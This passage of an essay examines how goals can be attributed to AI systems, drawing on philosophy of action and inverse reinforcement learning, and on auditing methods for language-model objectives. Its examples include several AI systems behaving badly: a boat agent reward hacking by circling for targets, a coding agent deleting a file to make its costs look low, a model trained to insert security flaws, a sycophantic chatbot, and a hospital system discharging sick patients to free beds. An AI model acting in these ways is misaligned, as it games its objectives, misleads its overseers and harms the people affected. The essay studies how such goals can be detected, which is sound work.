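Dray's account allows for bad goals, because it lets the historian add whatever the reader needs to make the agent's calculation work. This may be a false belief, as with Louis, or a purpose or principle that the historian would never share. The agent's reasons have to be good only in the sense that the act would have been appropriate if things had been as the agent supposed. By this standard, "it was after the targets" explains the boat's laps as well as "it was trying to win" would explain a well-run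 race.

Hempel defended the "covering-law" model, on which we explain an event by showing that general laws and the circumstances made it certain or likely. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), he objected that Dray's premises give us grounds to believe that withdrawing was reasonable, but no grounds to believe that Louis withdrew. People often fail to do the reasonable thing. Hempel therefore put a claim about how rational agents behave in place of Dray's judgement about what was appropriate:

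- A was in a situation of type C.
- A was a rational agent.
- In a situation of type C, any rational agent will do x.
- Therefore, A did x.

"Rational" here describes how A tends to behave, much as a test score might, and doesn't praise A. Hempel concluded that approving of an act does nothing to explain it. If we doubt Trevelyan's explanation, we should ask whether Louis was inclined to see withdrawal as the thing to do, regardless of whether it was.

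Hempel also doubted that there is always one rational choice. He imagined two urns, one with platinum and lead balls and the other with gold and silver balls, in unknown proportions. You may draw one ball from either urn and keep it. Suppose platinum, gold, silver and lead are worth 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 to you. A cautious person would compare the worst outcomes, 1 and 10, and pick the second urn, while a hopeful person would compare the best outcomes, 1,000 and 100, and pick the first. Two people could therefore want the same things, believe the same things about the urns, and still choose differently. Similarly, two trading programs with the same goal could make opposite trades, and to explain why, we would need to know how cautious each one was.

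*Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?* points out that few philosophers now accept the covering-law model, partly because of critics like Dray. But Hempel's objection doesn't depend on the model. Davidson made much the same demand when he argued that a reason explains an act only if the reason caused the act.

Dray was right that a law by itself can leave us puzzled. Suppose a chatbot gives a refund whenever a message contains a certain odd string of symbols. The rule predicts every refund but doesn't show any point in giving them. A good goal-citing explanation should therefore satisfy both men by showing that the act suited the goal and that the goal led the system to act. Neither requires the goal to be good. Hempel gives the example of a man who walks round a ladder because he thinks going under it would bring bad luck. We can explain his detour without asking whether he had grounds for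 this belief, and Hempel treats people's ends the same way.

### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

Dray's "reasons" could mean either of two things, which philosophers now call normative and motivating reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* defines a normative reason as one that favours an act, and a motivating reason as one that the agent took to favour the act and acted on. For example, reducing child obesity is a good reason for a government to tax sugary drinks. But the government might tax them because some ministers own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, which would explain the tax without justifying it.

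Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. The supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, though he has no normative reason to kill her. The encyclopedia also recognises explanatory reasons, which can explain an act even if the agent didn't see them as counting in its favour. Othello's jealousy is one of these, since he doesn't see his being jealous as a reason to kill her. Goals don't count as motivating reasons in this terminology either. If a chatbot is trying to get pensioners' savings, its motivating reason for writing to one of them, supposing it has such reasons, might be that she lives alone. We can cite the goal or the reason without suggesting that the chatbot ought to have written to her.

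Explaining an act also differs from excusing it. Suppose a host serves his guests a cake without knowing it is poisoned. Some philosophers say his ignorance may excuse him, but serving the cake was still unjustified. Others say a reasonable false belief can justify what he did. On either view, his wish to feed his guests explains why he served it. If he had known about the poison and wanted to kill them, that goal would explain the act just as well, but he would have no excuse.

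Othello's mistake also raises the question of whether a person can act for a reason that is false. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks so. He argues that the reasons we act on must be the sort of thing that could be good reasons. A good reason to take an umbrella is that it is raining, not that one believes it is. On Dancy's view, then, Othello's reason was that Desdemona had been unfaithful, even though she had not been. Dancy therefore accepts that a true explanation of an act can cite something false.

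Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'*, agrees with Dancy that what moves us is what we believe, rather than our believing it. But she denies that a falsehood can be a reason or explain anything. In her example, she gives her cousin money for his rent, but he actually wants it for a plasma television. It would sound absurd to say that he didn't need the money but she gave it to him because he did. What moved her was only an apparent reason, which is no more a reason than a fake Vermeer is a Vermeer. We can still explain the gift by saying that she believed he needed the money, because it is true that she believed it.

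Alvarez's phrasing seems better for explaining mistakes because it shows who made them. Suppose that a coding agent deletes the only copy of a file because it believes the file is a spare copy. "It deleted the file because the file was a spare copy" would mislead the owner, while "It deleted the file because it believed the file was a spare copy" would not. But Dancy and Alvarez could agree about what went wrong. They could also agree that the second explanation would be false if the agent had really deleted the file to make its storage costs look low. Dancy allows an explanation to cite a falsehood that the agent believed, but the explanation is still wrong if the observer is mistaken about the agent's goal.

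### Wanting what is bad

Dray let agents have any purpose at all. Many philosophers have thought that there is a limit, which they call the guise of the good. Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, defines it as the claim that an agent can want or intentionally pursue something only if, and because, it seems good to the agent in some respect. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, finds versions of it in Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas and Kant. "Good" need not mean morally good, since a burglar may see a necklace as good only for the money he can get for it.

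Elizabeth Anscombe revived the idea in *Intention* (1957) with the example of a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. We naturally ask what he wants it for. If he says he doesn't want it for anything and likes nothing about it, we can no longer make sense of his wanting it. Anscombe thought even Satan could pass this test when he says "Evil be thou my good". The good he sees in evil might be the freedom of a will that submits to nobody.

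Augustine seems to be a counterexample. As a boy he stole some pears, and he later wrote that he had loved the wrongdoing itself. Schmid, in *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft*, reports that scholars since Aquinas have usually read Augustine as showing that he was pursuing some good. But Schmid points out that Augustine gives two such explanations, which seem incompatible. This should worry defenders of the thesis, because if we can always find some good in an act by looking hard enough, the thesis may be as empty as Skinner suspected all talk of goals was.

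Taliaferro and Knuths (2023), in *How Sinful Is Sin?*, defend the view that people do what seems to them good, or the least bad thing available. They think this makes wrongdoing intelligible. If they are right, "he wanted to hurt her" is an incomplete explanation. We also need to know what good he saw in hurting her, which might be revenge or his friends' respect.

Michael Stocker argued in 1979 that people can want what is bad and can fail to want what is good. A depressed man may know that a walk would do him good and have no wish to go. This doesn't strictly refute the guise of the good, which is about what we want, not what we fail to want. A spiteful man is a better example, since he may want his enemy to suffer precisely because it would be bad for the enemy. A defender can say that the spiteful man sees some justice or satisfaction in the suffering, but it seems just as likely that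 he would be satisfied because he already wanted it.

David Velleman objected that Anscombe's Satan is too nice, because if he can pursue evil only by finding something good in it, he still loves the good at heart. Fremstedal (2023) notes that Velleman treats despair as almost a paradigm of wanting the bad as such. Someone in despair might tear up his life's work because it is worth keeping. Kieran Setiya also rejects the thesis that we pursue only what we see as good, arguing that we can act for a reason without thinking it a good one. According to Orsi, Bernard Williams made the related point that going from wanting something to thinking it good takes an extra step.

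On an intermediate view, which Alex Gregory calls the guise of reasons, we want to act only in ways we believe we have normative reason to act. He suggests that Velleman holds a similar view despite rejecting the guise of the good.

On the critics' view, an explanation of a harmful act can stop at the harm, while on the defenders' view it has to continue until it reaches something that seemed good to the agent. They disagree about when an explanation is complete, and neither side has to claim that harmful goals explain less well than decent ones.

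Trained systems are awkward for defenders of the thesis, because the boat presumably had no view about whether hitting targets was good. If DQN counts as seeing an action as good whenever it gives the action a high value, the thesis amounts to little more than the claim that DQN chooses what it chooses. A defender could deny that such systems have goals in the full sense, or apply the thesis only to creatures that can think of things as good. Setiya's view needs less adjustment, because it does not require approval.

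Someone investigating a harmful system should still ask Anscombe's question, "What for?", because the harm may be only a means to something else, as staying switched on was for the robot that had to fetch the coffee. But a model that developers trained to put security flaws into code may have no further goal, and an investigator who insisted on finding one might invent it.

### What the explanation is for

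How useful an explanation is depends partly on who wants it. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) judge an explanation of an AI system by what people understand from it. They consider it effective if the system's behaviour in other cases does not contradict that understanding.

Jacovi and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign, and at that speed a bump it couldn't detect threw it off the road. People who hear about the crash will think of the car as believing the limit was 50 and wanting to drive at 50. They also need to hear about the debris and the bump, which they could not have worked out from the car's goal. Jacovi and colleagues warn that when an explanation leaves such things out, people fill the gaps by imagining how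 they would have acted.

Their definition deliberately doesn't require an explanation to be correct, because we usually can't check it against what happened inside the system. They accept an explanation as good enough if a reasonable search for contradictions finds none. This standard is sensible in everyday cases but risky when the first contradiction could be someone's death.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide when patients can go home. The system discharges a man who is still ill, and he dies. Perhaps it was trying to discharge people once they were well, as the hospital intended, but someone had entered his blood test wrongly. Or perhaps it was trying to always keep a bed free, however ill the patients were. The table compares what people can do with a correct explanation in each case, and what happens if the hospital gives the first explanation when the second is true.

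| Who is asking | (a) Correct and intended: "it was judging who was well" | (b) Correct and harmful: "it was freeing beds" | (c) Incorrect: "it was judging who was well", when it was freeing beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person (his daughter) | Can look for the wrong fact behind the decision | Can challenge the decision without disputing his test results | Argues about test results that made no difference |
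| Auditor | Knows what to check, but may learn little | Knows which other cases to reopen | Approves a dangerous system |
| Engineer | Corrects the records and leaves the reward alone | Looks for the fault in the reward | Improves a system that is still pursuing the wrong goal |
| Accident investigator | Looks for causes other than the goal | Finds a cause that could kill again | Closes the case too soon |

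In the first case, the daughter can ask for her father's records and find the wrong blood test. She can still complain, because the system's decent goal does not justify sending a sick man home. In the second, she can complain whatever the records say, because anyone can see that a shortage of beds is no evidence that a man is well, just as the snow behind a husky was no evidence that it was a wolf. In the third, she may spend months proving that a test was wrong, and if she succeeds, the hospital will correct the test and go on discharging sick people.

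An auditor who knows the system has the intended goal can check whether the patients it discharged were well. If she knows it was freeing beds, she can start with the discharges from days when the wards were full. Suppose the system discharged 10,000 patients, 500 of them on those days, and all 50 of its dangerous discharges were among the 500. A random sample of 100 from the full list would contain 0.5 dangerous discharges on average, while one from the crowded days would contain ten. If she wrongly believed the system had the intended goal, she would probably look for patients with unusual test results, find little wrong and approve the system.

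If the goal is the intended one, the engineer should fix how records reach the system and leave its reward alone. If the system is freeing beds, he should look at the reward, which may have penalised full wards. If he has the wrong explanation, he might give the system more data about patients' health. This could make things worse, because the system could use the data to identify the patients likely to stay longest, who are often the sickest.

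If an accident investigator learns that the system was pursuing the intended goal, she has reason to look for another cause, like the debris on the camera. A harmful goal could cause another accident whenever the wards fill up, and finding one would lead her to ask who chose the reward. She would still have to show that the goal changed the outcome for this man. If she wrongly believed that the system was judging who was well, she might blame a clerk for a typing error and close the case.

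A correct account of a harmful goal can be the most useful of the three because it changes what people do. Dray observed that we ask for explanations when an act doesn't fit our assumptions, and that a historian's story corrects those assumptions. Most people would already have assumed that the hospital's system was judging who was well, so confirming this corrects very little. Learning that it was freeing beds gives all four people something to do that they probably wouldn't have done otherwise.

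An incorrect explanation can be worse than none, since people who know that they don't have an explanation may keep looking for one. It can also lead people to blame a good system. If everyone believed that the system's goal was to free beds when the real problem was a mistyped blood test, the hospital might scrap the system and feed the same bad records to its replacement. Some errors hardly matter, such as saying that the boat's goal was to earn points when it was to hit targets, as long as the two go together. But mistaking a goal of freeing beds for the one the hospital intended could lead to deaths and still be hard to notice. While the wards are quiet, a system with that goal has no need to send sick patients home, so it might behave for months exactly as the hospital intended.

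## Whether behaviour can show which goal a system has

The hospital could not have told from its records of quiet months whether its system aimed to judge who was well or to free beds. Inverse reinforcement learning is the area of computer science that studies how much behaviour can reveal about goals. It starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, which is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning.

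Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They thought a solution could help machines learn a task from an expert's example, and help scientists work out what a natural system is optimising. They assumed that the agent they were watching behaved perfectly. A reward function then fits the agent's policy π if, in every situation s, the action it takes is worth at least as much as any other:

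Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every action a

Here, as with DQN, Q(s, a) is the expected total of future rewards. Many reward functions pass this test, and lecture notes by Mario Martin point out that a reward of zero for everything always does. If every action earns the boat zero, it can't do better than circling the lagoon, so the zero reward fits its laps perfectly. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but they offered it only as a heuristic. An agent's real goal might be one for which its chosen action was only slightly better than the next best.

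Real agents also make mistakes. Many researchers therefore assume that an agent is "noisily optimal", meaning that it usually takes good actions and sometimes takes worse ones. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list this as one of the three most common models of how behaviour depends on reward. The probability of taking action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

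The sum runs over every available action b, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random. If there are two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, an agent with β = 1 picks the better one 73 percent of the time, and an agent with β = 5 picks it 99 percent of the time.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

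Different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour everywhere. Suppose OpenAI had given its boat ten extra points every second, whatever it did. In a run of fixed length, the extra points would have been the same for every course, so they would not have changed which course scored best. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "background" reward. It doesn't affect behaviour as long as the agent can't change how long the run lasts. If crossing the finish line ended the run, the extra points would give the boat an incentive not to cross it.

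Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best choice unchanged, just as counting pay in cents instead of dollars doesn't change which job pays more. For a noisy agent, doubling every reward and halving β, which sets how consistently the agent picks higher-reward options, leaves its choice probabilities unchanged. An observer therefore can't tell whether an agent has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has preferences half as strong and chooses more carefully.

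Potential-based shaping, which DeepMind mentioned in connection with the boat, is less obvious. If Φ(s) is the value that the designers give to situation s, and γ is the discount, the reward for moving from s to s′ becomes

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential function Φ is 2 for one room and 0 everywhere else. The new reward function adds 1.8 for entering the room and subtracts 2 for leaving it. Since the subtraction comes one step later, it is discounted to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the two cancel. Anyone reading the reward function might think the agent valued the room, but the agent would visit no more often than before. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), a 1999 proof established that such changes never alter which policies are best.

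Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other. Two of these are rescaling and potential-based shaping, and the third moves reward between the possible random outcomes of an action without changing its average. For example, a machine that earns 2 points for heads and none for tails has the same incentive to toss a fair coin as one that earns 1 point either way, so the two would behave alike unless the coin were biased.

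This kind of ambiguity rarely matters to someone explaining what a system did. If the boat's points were doubled, for example, nobody would say it had a new goal. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a related kind of noisy agent in a world whose workings the observer knows, behaviour determines the reward except for potential-based shaping and for rewards in circumstances that never arise. But we worry about those circumstances, because a harmful goal may not affect behaviour until they arise.

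### A coin at the end of a corridor

In a hypothetical example, an agent moves one cell at a time along a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. In training, cell 5 always contains a coin, and the agent learns to walk right. Its goal may be to reach the coin or to reach the right end of the corridor. The same question arises in CoinRun, a well-known video game experiment.

In training, both goals reward exactly the same steps, so they give every action the same value and probability. As with the keys and boxes, an observer who starts by thinking the two goals equally likely will still think so after watching a million runs.

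Now put the coin in cell 2 and start the agent in cell 3. Suppose that reaching its goal is worth 1 to the agent, that the discount is 0.9 and β is 5, and that a run ends only when the agent reaches the cell its goal rewards. If it wants the coin, a step left gets there at once and is worth 1. A step right takes it to cell 4, two steps away from the coin, so that step is worth 0.9² = 0.81. The probability of a step right is then

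exp(5 × 0.81) / [exp(5 × 0.81) + exp(5 × 1)] ≈ 57 / (57 + 148) ≈ 0.28

If the agent wants to reach the right-hand end, stepping right leaves it one step away, which is worth 0.9, while stepping left leaves it three steps away, which is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The same formula now gives a probability of about 0.70.

| Goal | Value of a step left | Value of a step right | Probability of a step right |
|---|---|---|---|
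| Reach the coin | 1 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Reach the right end | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

If the agent steps right, the probability that it wants the right end rises from 0.5 to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.28), or about 0.72. If the observer puts it back in cell 3 twice more and it steps right both times, the probability rises to 0.70³ / (0.70³ + 0.28³), or about 0.94, assuming the three choices are independent. Three steps with the coin moved therefore nearly settle which goal the agent has, which would remain uncertain even after a million training runs.

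An observer can choose which behaviour to look at, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* notes that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity about a system's goal. In principle, someone who could watch a perfectly rational agent in every possible environment could eliminate all of that ambiguity except the choice of units.

However, the figure of 0.94 depends on the assumption that the agent has one of these two goals. An agent that moves at random will step right three times in a row in one out of eight trials. The same calculation would then make the observer 94 percent confident that the agent's goal was to reach the right end, even though it had no goal. An agent that had only acquired a habit of stepping right would mislead the observer in every trial.

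### Separating goals from mistakes

The calculation also assumes that the agent knows where the coin is. Suppose it wants the coin but has seen it in cell 5 so often that it doesn't notice the coin has moved. It will then step right with probability 0.70, exactly as if it wanted the right end. An observer who starts by giving all three explanations equal probability will, after seeing three steps right, assign about 0.48 each to "it wants the right end" and "it wants the coin and thinks it is in cell 5", and 0.03 to "it wants the coin and knows where it is".

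Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is completely general. They were thinking of machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies equally to people watching machines. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, along with its biases and other failings. An observer sees only the policy π, and any pair that satisfies

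p(R) = π

fits what the observer sees. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The proof is very short, because a planner that ignores R and always produces π will do. They also assume that the observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so watching it for longer can't help. Moving the coin narrowed down the agent's goal only because the formula for a noisily optimal agent had already fixed the planner.

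Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the silly pairs can't be rejected for being complicated, because some of the silliest are among the simplest. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In one of these simple pairs, the agent wants nothing and just happens to act as it does. In another, it wants at each moment to do exactly what it does. In a third, it wants the opposite and always chooses the option it likes least. Given the policy, a few lines of code can produce any of these pairs. Any sensible pair (p, R) also has a twin (−p, −R), which reverses both the goal and the way the agent pursues it. The twin behaves identically, and its program needs little more than two extra minus signs.

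The account of a human being that we would accept is probably much longer. In one study of a bias called anchoring, the amount people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include that difference and many others like it. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their case as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative arguments. The rest of their case depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived language any pair can have the shortest program.

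"It wants to win and plays well" and "it wants to lose and plays terribly" shorten the description of a chess computer's behaviour by almost the same amount. This is awkward for Dennett, who justified attributing goals partly by how much they shorten such descriptions. He could reply that he always starts by assuming the agent is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann think everyone needs a premise of this kind. They call it a "normative assumption" because it concerns what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't be learned from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, and conclude that people must share such assumptions.

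A system that maximises a goal behaves the same as one that minimises its opposite, but this is also less worrying than it looks. Suppose one chess program scores every move and plays the one with the highest score, while another reverses the sign of every score and plays the one with the lowest. It would be odd to say that only the first wants to win, because they seem to differ only in how they represent the scores.

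A chatbot that praises bad business plans is a harder case. It may want its users to like it, or it may want to help them and overestimate how much encouragement helps. These explanations call for different fixes, since better information about failed businesses might be enough in the second case. We could give the chatbot that information and see whether it becomes more critical. If it doesn't, someone can still say that it wants to help but is bad at learning from evidence. Each such excuse requires assuming a slightly stranger planner, and the behaviour alone doesn't show when to stop making excuses. An engineer with access to the model's internals might do better, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about observers who see only the policy.

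### When the observer has the wrong model of the agent

In practice, researchers choose a model of the agent's rationality and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate study what happens when it isn't. Write f for the observer's model of how rewards lead to behaviour, g for how the agent really works, and R* for the agent's true reward function. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward function R_H for which

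f(R_H) = g(R*)

The observer's mistake about the agent is harmless if R_H still favours the same policies as R*. For example, using the wrong β in the noisily optimal model is harmless as long as the observer can infer rewards of any size, because the observer will misjudge how strong the agent's preferences are but still rank them correctly.

A mistake about the discount can be much worse. Suppose a robot can pick up one coin a step away or four coins four steps away, and it values each coin equally. Its discount is 0.5 per step, so the four coins, which are three steps further away, are worth only 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5 coins to it, and it takes the single coin. An observer who assumes a discount of 0.9 will calculate that the three extra steps multiply a reward's value by 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The observer will conclude that the robot values four coins less than 1.4 times as much as one, and so has little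 interest in extra coins, when in fact it is impatient. A patient robot built with the inferred reward function and a discount of 0.9 would also leave the four coins behind.

Skalse and Abate found that none of the three standard models of behaviour tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions affect the world. The noisily optimal model tolerates some other errors, while the model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates none. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a chosen limit.

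*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews experimental evidence. Chan and colleagues confirmed that a wrong model of the agent can produce large errors in the inferred reward, and that improving the model reduces them. Freedman and colleagues found that being wrong about which options the agent had can be catastrophic. For example, if a chatbot made up an answer that we thought it could have looked up, we might infer that it didn't care about the truth. But the made-up answer would be much weaker evidence of that if the chatbot had no way to look anything up.

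Skalse and Abate think that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of such errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Developers know more about a trained system than anyone knows about a person. For example, they know the discount they used in training. But the system may not have learned to plan using that discount, just as the agent with the keys did not learn the goal of opening boxes.

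### What an agent expected to happen

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that, after ordinary training, it is generally impossible to look up what an agent expects to happen when it acts. Doing so might otherwise help an observer avoid these difficulties. They consider methods, such as DQN, that learn a value for each action. They want to know which future events led the agent to prefer one action to another, and do not try to interpret its internal computations.

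Yau and colleagues use a small example to prove that when there is more than one best policy, no method of explaining an agent after training can be guaranteed to recover its intended outcomes. In the example, an agent starts at a junction and can go up or down. On either branch, it then chooses between an option that earns 2 points and one that earns 1. Both routes can earn 2 points, so after training the agent gives the junction a value of 2. This value doesn't show whether the agent expects to earn the points on the upper branch or the lower one.

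The proof is narrower than that conclusion suggests, because it shows only that a single value doesn't reveal the agent's route. An observer with a working copy of the agent can run it and see where it goes. Yau and colleagues reply that what an agent does can differ from what it learned to expect. They trained one agent to play blackjack from a small, fixed set of past games. It stopped taking cards early because it had learned to overestimate the risk of going bust. Someone who only watched it play might have thought it was trying to play safe, when it was trying to win and was wrong about the odds.

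They discovered this by recording extra information during training. Every time the program adjusts the value of an action, it makes a matching adjustment to a "belief map", H:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

This is DQN's rule with the reward replaced by 1(s, a), a marker for the situation and action that just occurred. α sets the size of each adjustment. H therefore adds up how often the agent expects to reach each later situation, with distant visits counting for less. Multiplying each expected visit by the reward it brings and adding up the results gives Q(s, a). In the junction example, the belief map for a step leading up to the junction would show which branch the agent expected to take. In a game where the agent drives a taxi, Yau and colleagues compared the maps for the agent's best and second-best moves and found two different routes that were equally good.

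The match between H and Q is guaranteed only when the agent keeps its values in a table and every entry starts at zero. The guarantee does not hold for neural networks, though Yau and colleagues obtained useful maps from them in tests. They warn that if the method attributed the wrong intention to an agent, people might "correct" harmless behaviour or blame the wrong party for an accident.

Even a perfect belief map would not reveal an agent's goal, because it shows the outcome the agent expects but not which part of that outcome the agent wants. In the corridor, a map recorded during training would show that the agent expected to end up in cell 5, whether it wanted the coin or the right end.

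### Inferring the objectives of language models

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models, treating a prompt as the situation and the model's answer as the action. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tested their method on models whose training objective they had chosen. They used reinforcement learning to make a language model less toxic, with a separate program scoring each answer's toxicity. They then gave the original and retrained models the same prompts and looked for a reward function that usually scored the retrained model's answer higher.

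They assumed that the reward R(o) for an answer o is a weighted sum of numerical features, which they took from the language model's own representation of the text. The probability of preferring the retrained model's answer o⁺ to the original's answer o⁻ is then

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)]))

This is the formula for a noisily optimal agent choosing between two options, with α in place of β. Many sets of weights could fit the same pairs, so Bou and colleagues kept a range of possible weights instead of picking the best set. The range was broad at first, and they narrowed it over five batches of pairs.

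The inferred reward favoured the retrained model's answer in 75.2 percent of pairs for a model with one billion parameters and 77.3 percent for one with eight billion, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the training objective was helpfulness, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 percent. Accuracy was a poor guide to how much uncertainty remained. Fitting the smaller toxicity model in one round gave 76.0 percent, slightly higher than fitting it in five, but left a far wider range of possible weights. The logarithm of the measure used for this range was −196 after one round and −897 after five.

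Bou and colleagues then used the inferred rewards to train the original model. With the reward inferred from only the first batch, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and its toxicity fell about as much as it had with the original scoring program. An inferred reward can therefore look like a reasonable description of past behaviour and still be a poor training target.

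The range of possible weights can also help detect problems. Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to identify the answers to those prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they reached only about 0.55 to 0.58 using the toxicity score alone, but 0.86 to 0.88 using the amount of disagreement between the plausible reward functions.

These results are promising, but they don't establish that the method finds "what LLMs are truly trying to achieve", as Bou and colleagues put it. The models were fairly small, the answers were only about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the reward had to be a simple weighted sum. A shrinking range means the evidence favours some weights over others, which can happen even if no weighted sum describes the model's goal. If contemptuous answers in these pairs nearly always contained rude words, "avoid rude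 words" and "avoid contempt" would also fit almost equally well, like the coin and the right end, until someone tried prompts that invited polite contempt.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes Obj-Disco, a method that produces objectives in plain English. It requires the reward signal used in training and copies of the model saved at different stages. At each step, Obj-Disco finds the prompts where its current list of objectives explains the rewards worst, and has another language model describe how the answers to those prompts changed during training. It picks the description that most improves the fit to the rewards, and keeps it if other language models can use it to score answers consistently and those scores change predictably over training.

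To test a finished list of discovered objectives, Chen and colleagues trained a fresh model on it and measured how much of the original reward the model earned. In every setting they tried, it came to earn over 90 percent as much as the model trained on the original reward. People also compared answers from four models, each trained on a different list, with an answer from the originally trained model. They judged the Obj-Disco model's answer the most similar 35.6 percent of the time, compared with 27.1 percent for the best rival, which is a modest advantage.

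One test used a public reward model designed to encourage helpfulness. In one trial, Obj-Disco found that the model rewarded clear, specific advice (with a weight of 0.35), long answers (0.27) and an objective it described as "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08). Chen and colleagues ran 34 trials and had a language model judge whether each method's list of objectives included a misaligned one. Obj-Disco's list did in 58.8 percent of trials. Asking a language model to suggest objectives from a random sample of answers never produced one. Choosing from 15 objectives that people had written in advance produced one in 44.1 percent of trials, but this method works only if someone has already thought of the problem.

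An auditor who ran Obj-Disco once would therefore have missed the problem about two times in five. The descriptions may also be hard for people to apply. Participants who saw examples that Obj-Disco had chosen to illustrate an objective picked the right one from four options 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 25.5 percent for randomly chosen examples, which is no better than guessing.

Obj-Disco helps developers discover misspecification by showing them what their reward signal encourages. Developers who learn that their reward for helpfulness also favours advice on breaking the law can change it before they train another model. Goal misgeneralization is harder to find this way. If the reward in the corridor was for reaching the coin, a perfect description of that reward would mention the coin, but the agent's goal might still be to reach the right end.

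## Whether the attributed goal predicts behaviour in new situations

Moving the coin in the corridor can suggest that the agent doesn't want it, but can't show whether the agent wants to reach the right-hand end or just has a habit of stepping right. To tell a goal from a habit, an observer has to compare how well each predicts the agent's behaviour. Researchers have devised formal ways to do this.

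### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the fact that we can describe any system in two ways. We can treat it as a "device", which follows a rule linking inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", which tries to achieve something. An observer who begins by thinking the two equally likely can compare them using Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

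It matters here, as it did for Dennett, whether the goal is a simpler description of the system than the alternatives. Newton's laws predict a thrown stone's path more directly than a wish to reach the ground does. A thermostat's rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. The go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that can play well just by reacting to each position, and "it wants to win at go" is a far shorter description of that network than the list of numbers that make it up.

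Orseau and colleagues tried their test on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their model, an agent wants one of the balloons and usually makes the best move towards it. A device chooses each move based only on its previous move and what is in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these and four possible moves for each, which allows about 280 trillion different devices. The observer doesn't know which device to expect or how often an agent would make mistakes, so the calculation averages over all the possibilities.

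Suppose the triangle makes ten moves towards a balloon, each the only best move. An agent that wanted this balloon would make those moves with probability 1/11, averaged over every possible error rate. Since the agent could want any of four balloons, the probability falls to 1/44, or about 0.023, ignoring any contribution from the other three goals. If the route is a straight line, a device meets the same situation ten times and has to make the same move each time, which has a probability of about 0.0035. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then 0.87. If the route winds through five different situations, twice each, a device needs a separate rule for each situation, while a single goal still explains every move. The probability for a device falls to 0.00001, and the probability that the triangle is an agent rises above 99.9 percent.

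In the tests, a triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon was over 900 times more likely to be an agent than a device. One that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, and one that ran in circles counted as a device. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then went to another looked like a device until the researchers allowed agents to change goals.

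A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall also counted as a device. The test could not have found a goal of avoiding walls, though Orseau and colleagues admit that this description is tempting, because they had chosen the four candidate goals by hand and all four were balloons. Including every possible goal would create the opposite problem, because some goal would reward exactly the path the triangle took. They suggest giving complicated goals a lower starting probability, but they did not need to do this with four balloons.

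The model of an agent's mistakes is also rather crude, because it treats them as random. An observer using it might therefore classify an agent as a device if the agent kept acting on the same false belief, like the boat with the frozen screen.

### A score for how well a goal predicts

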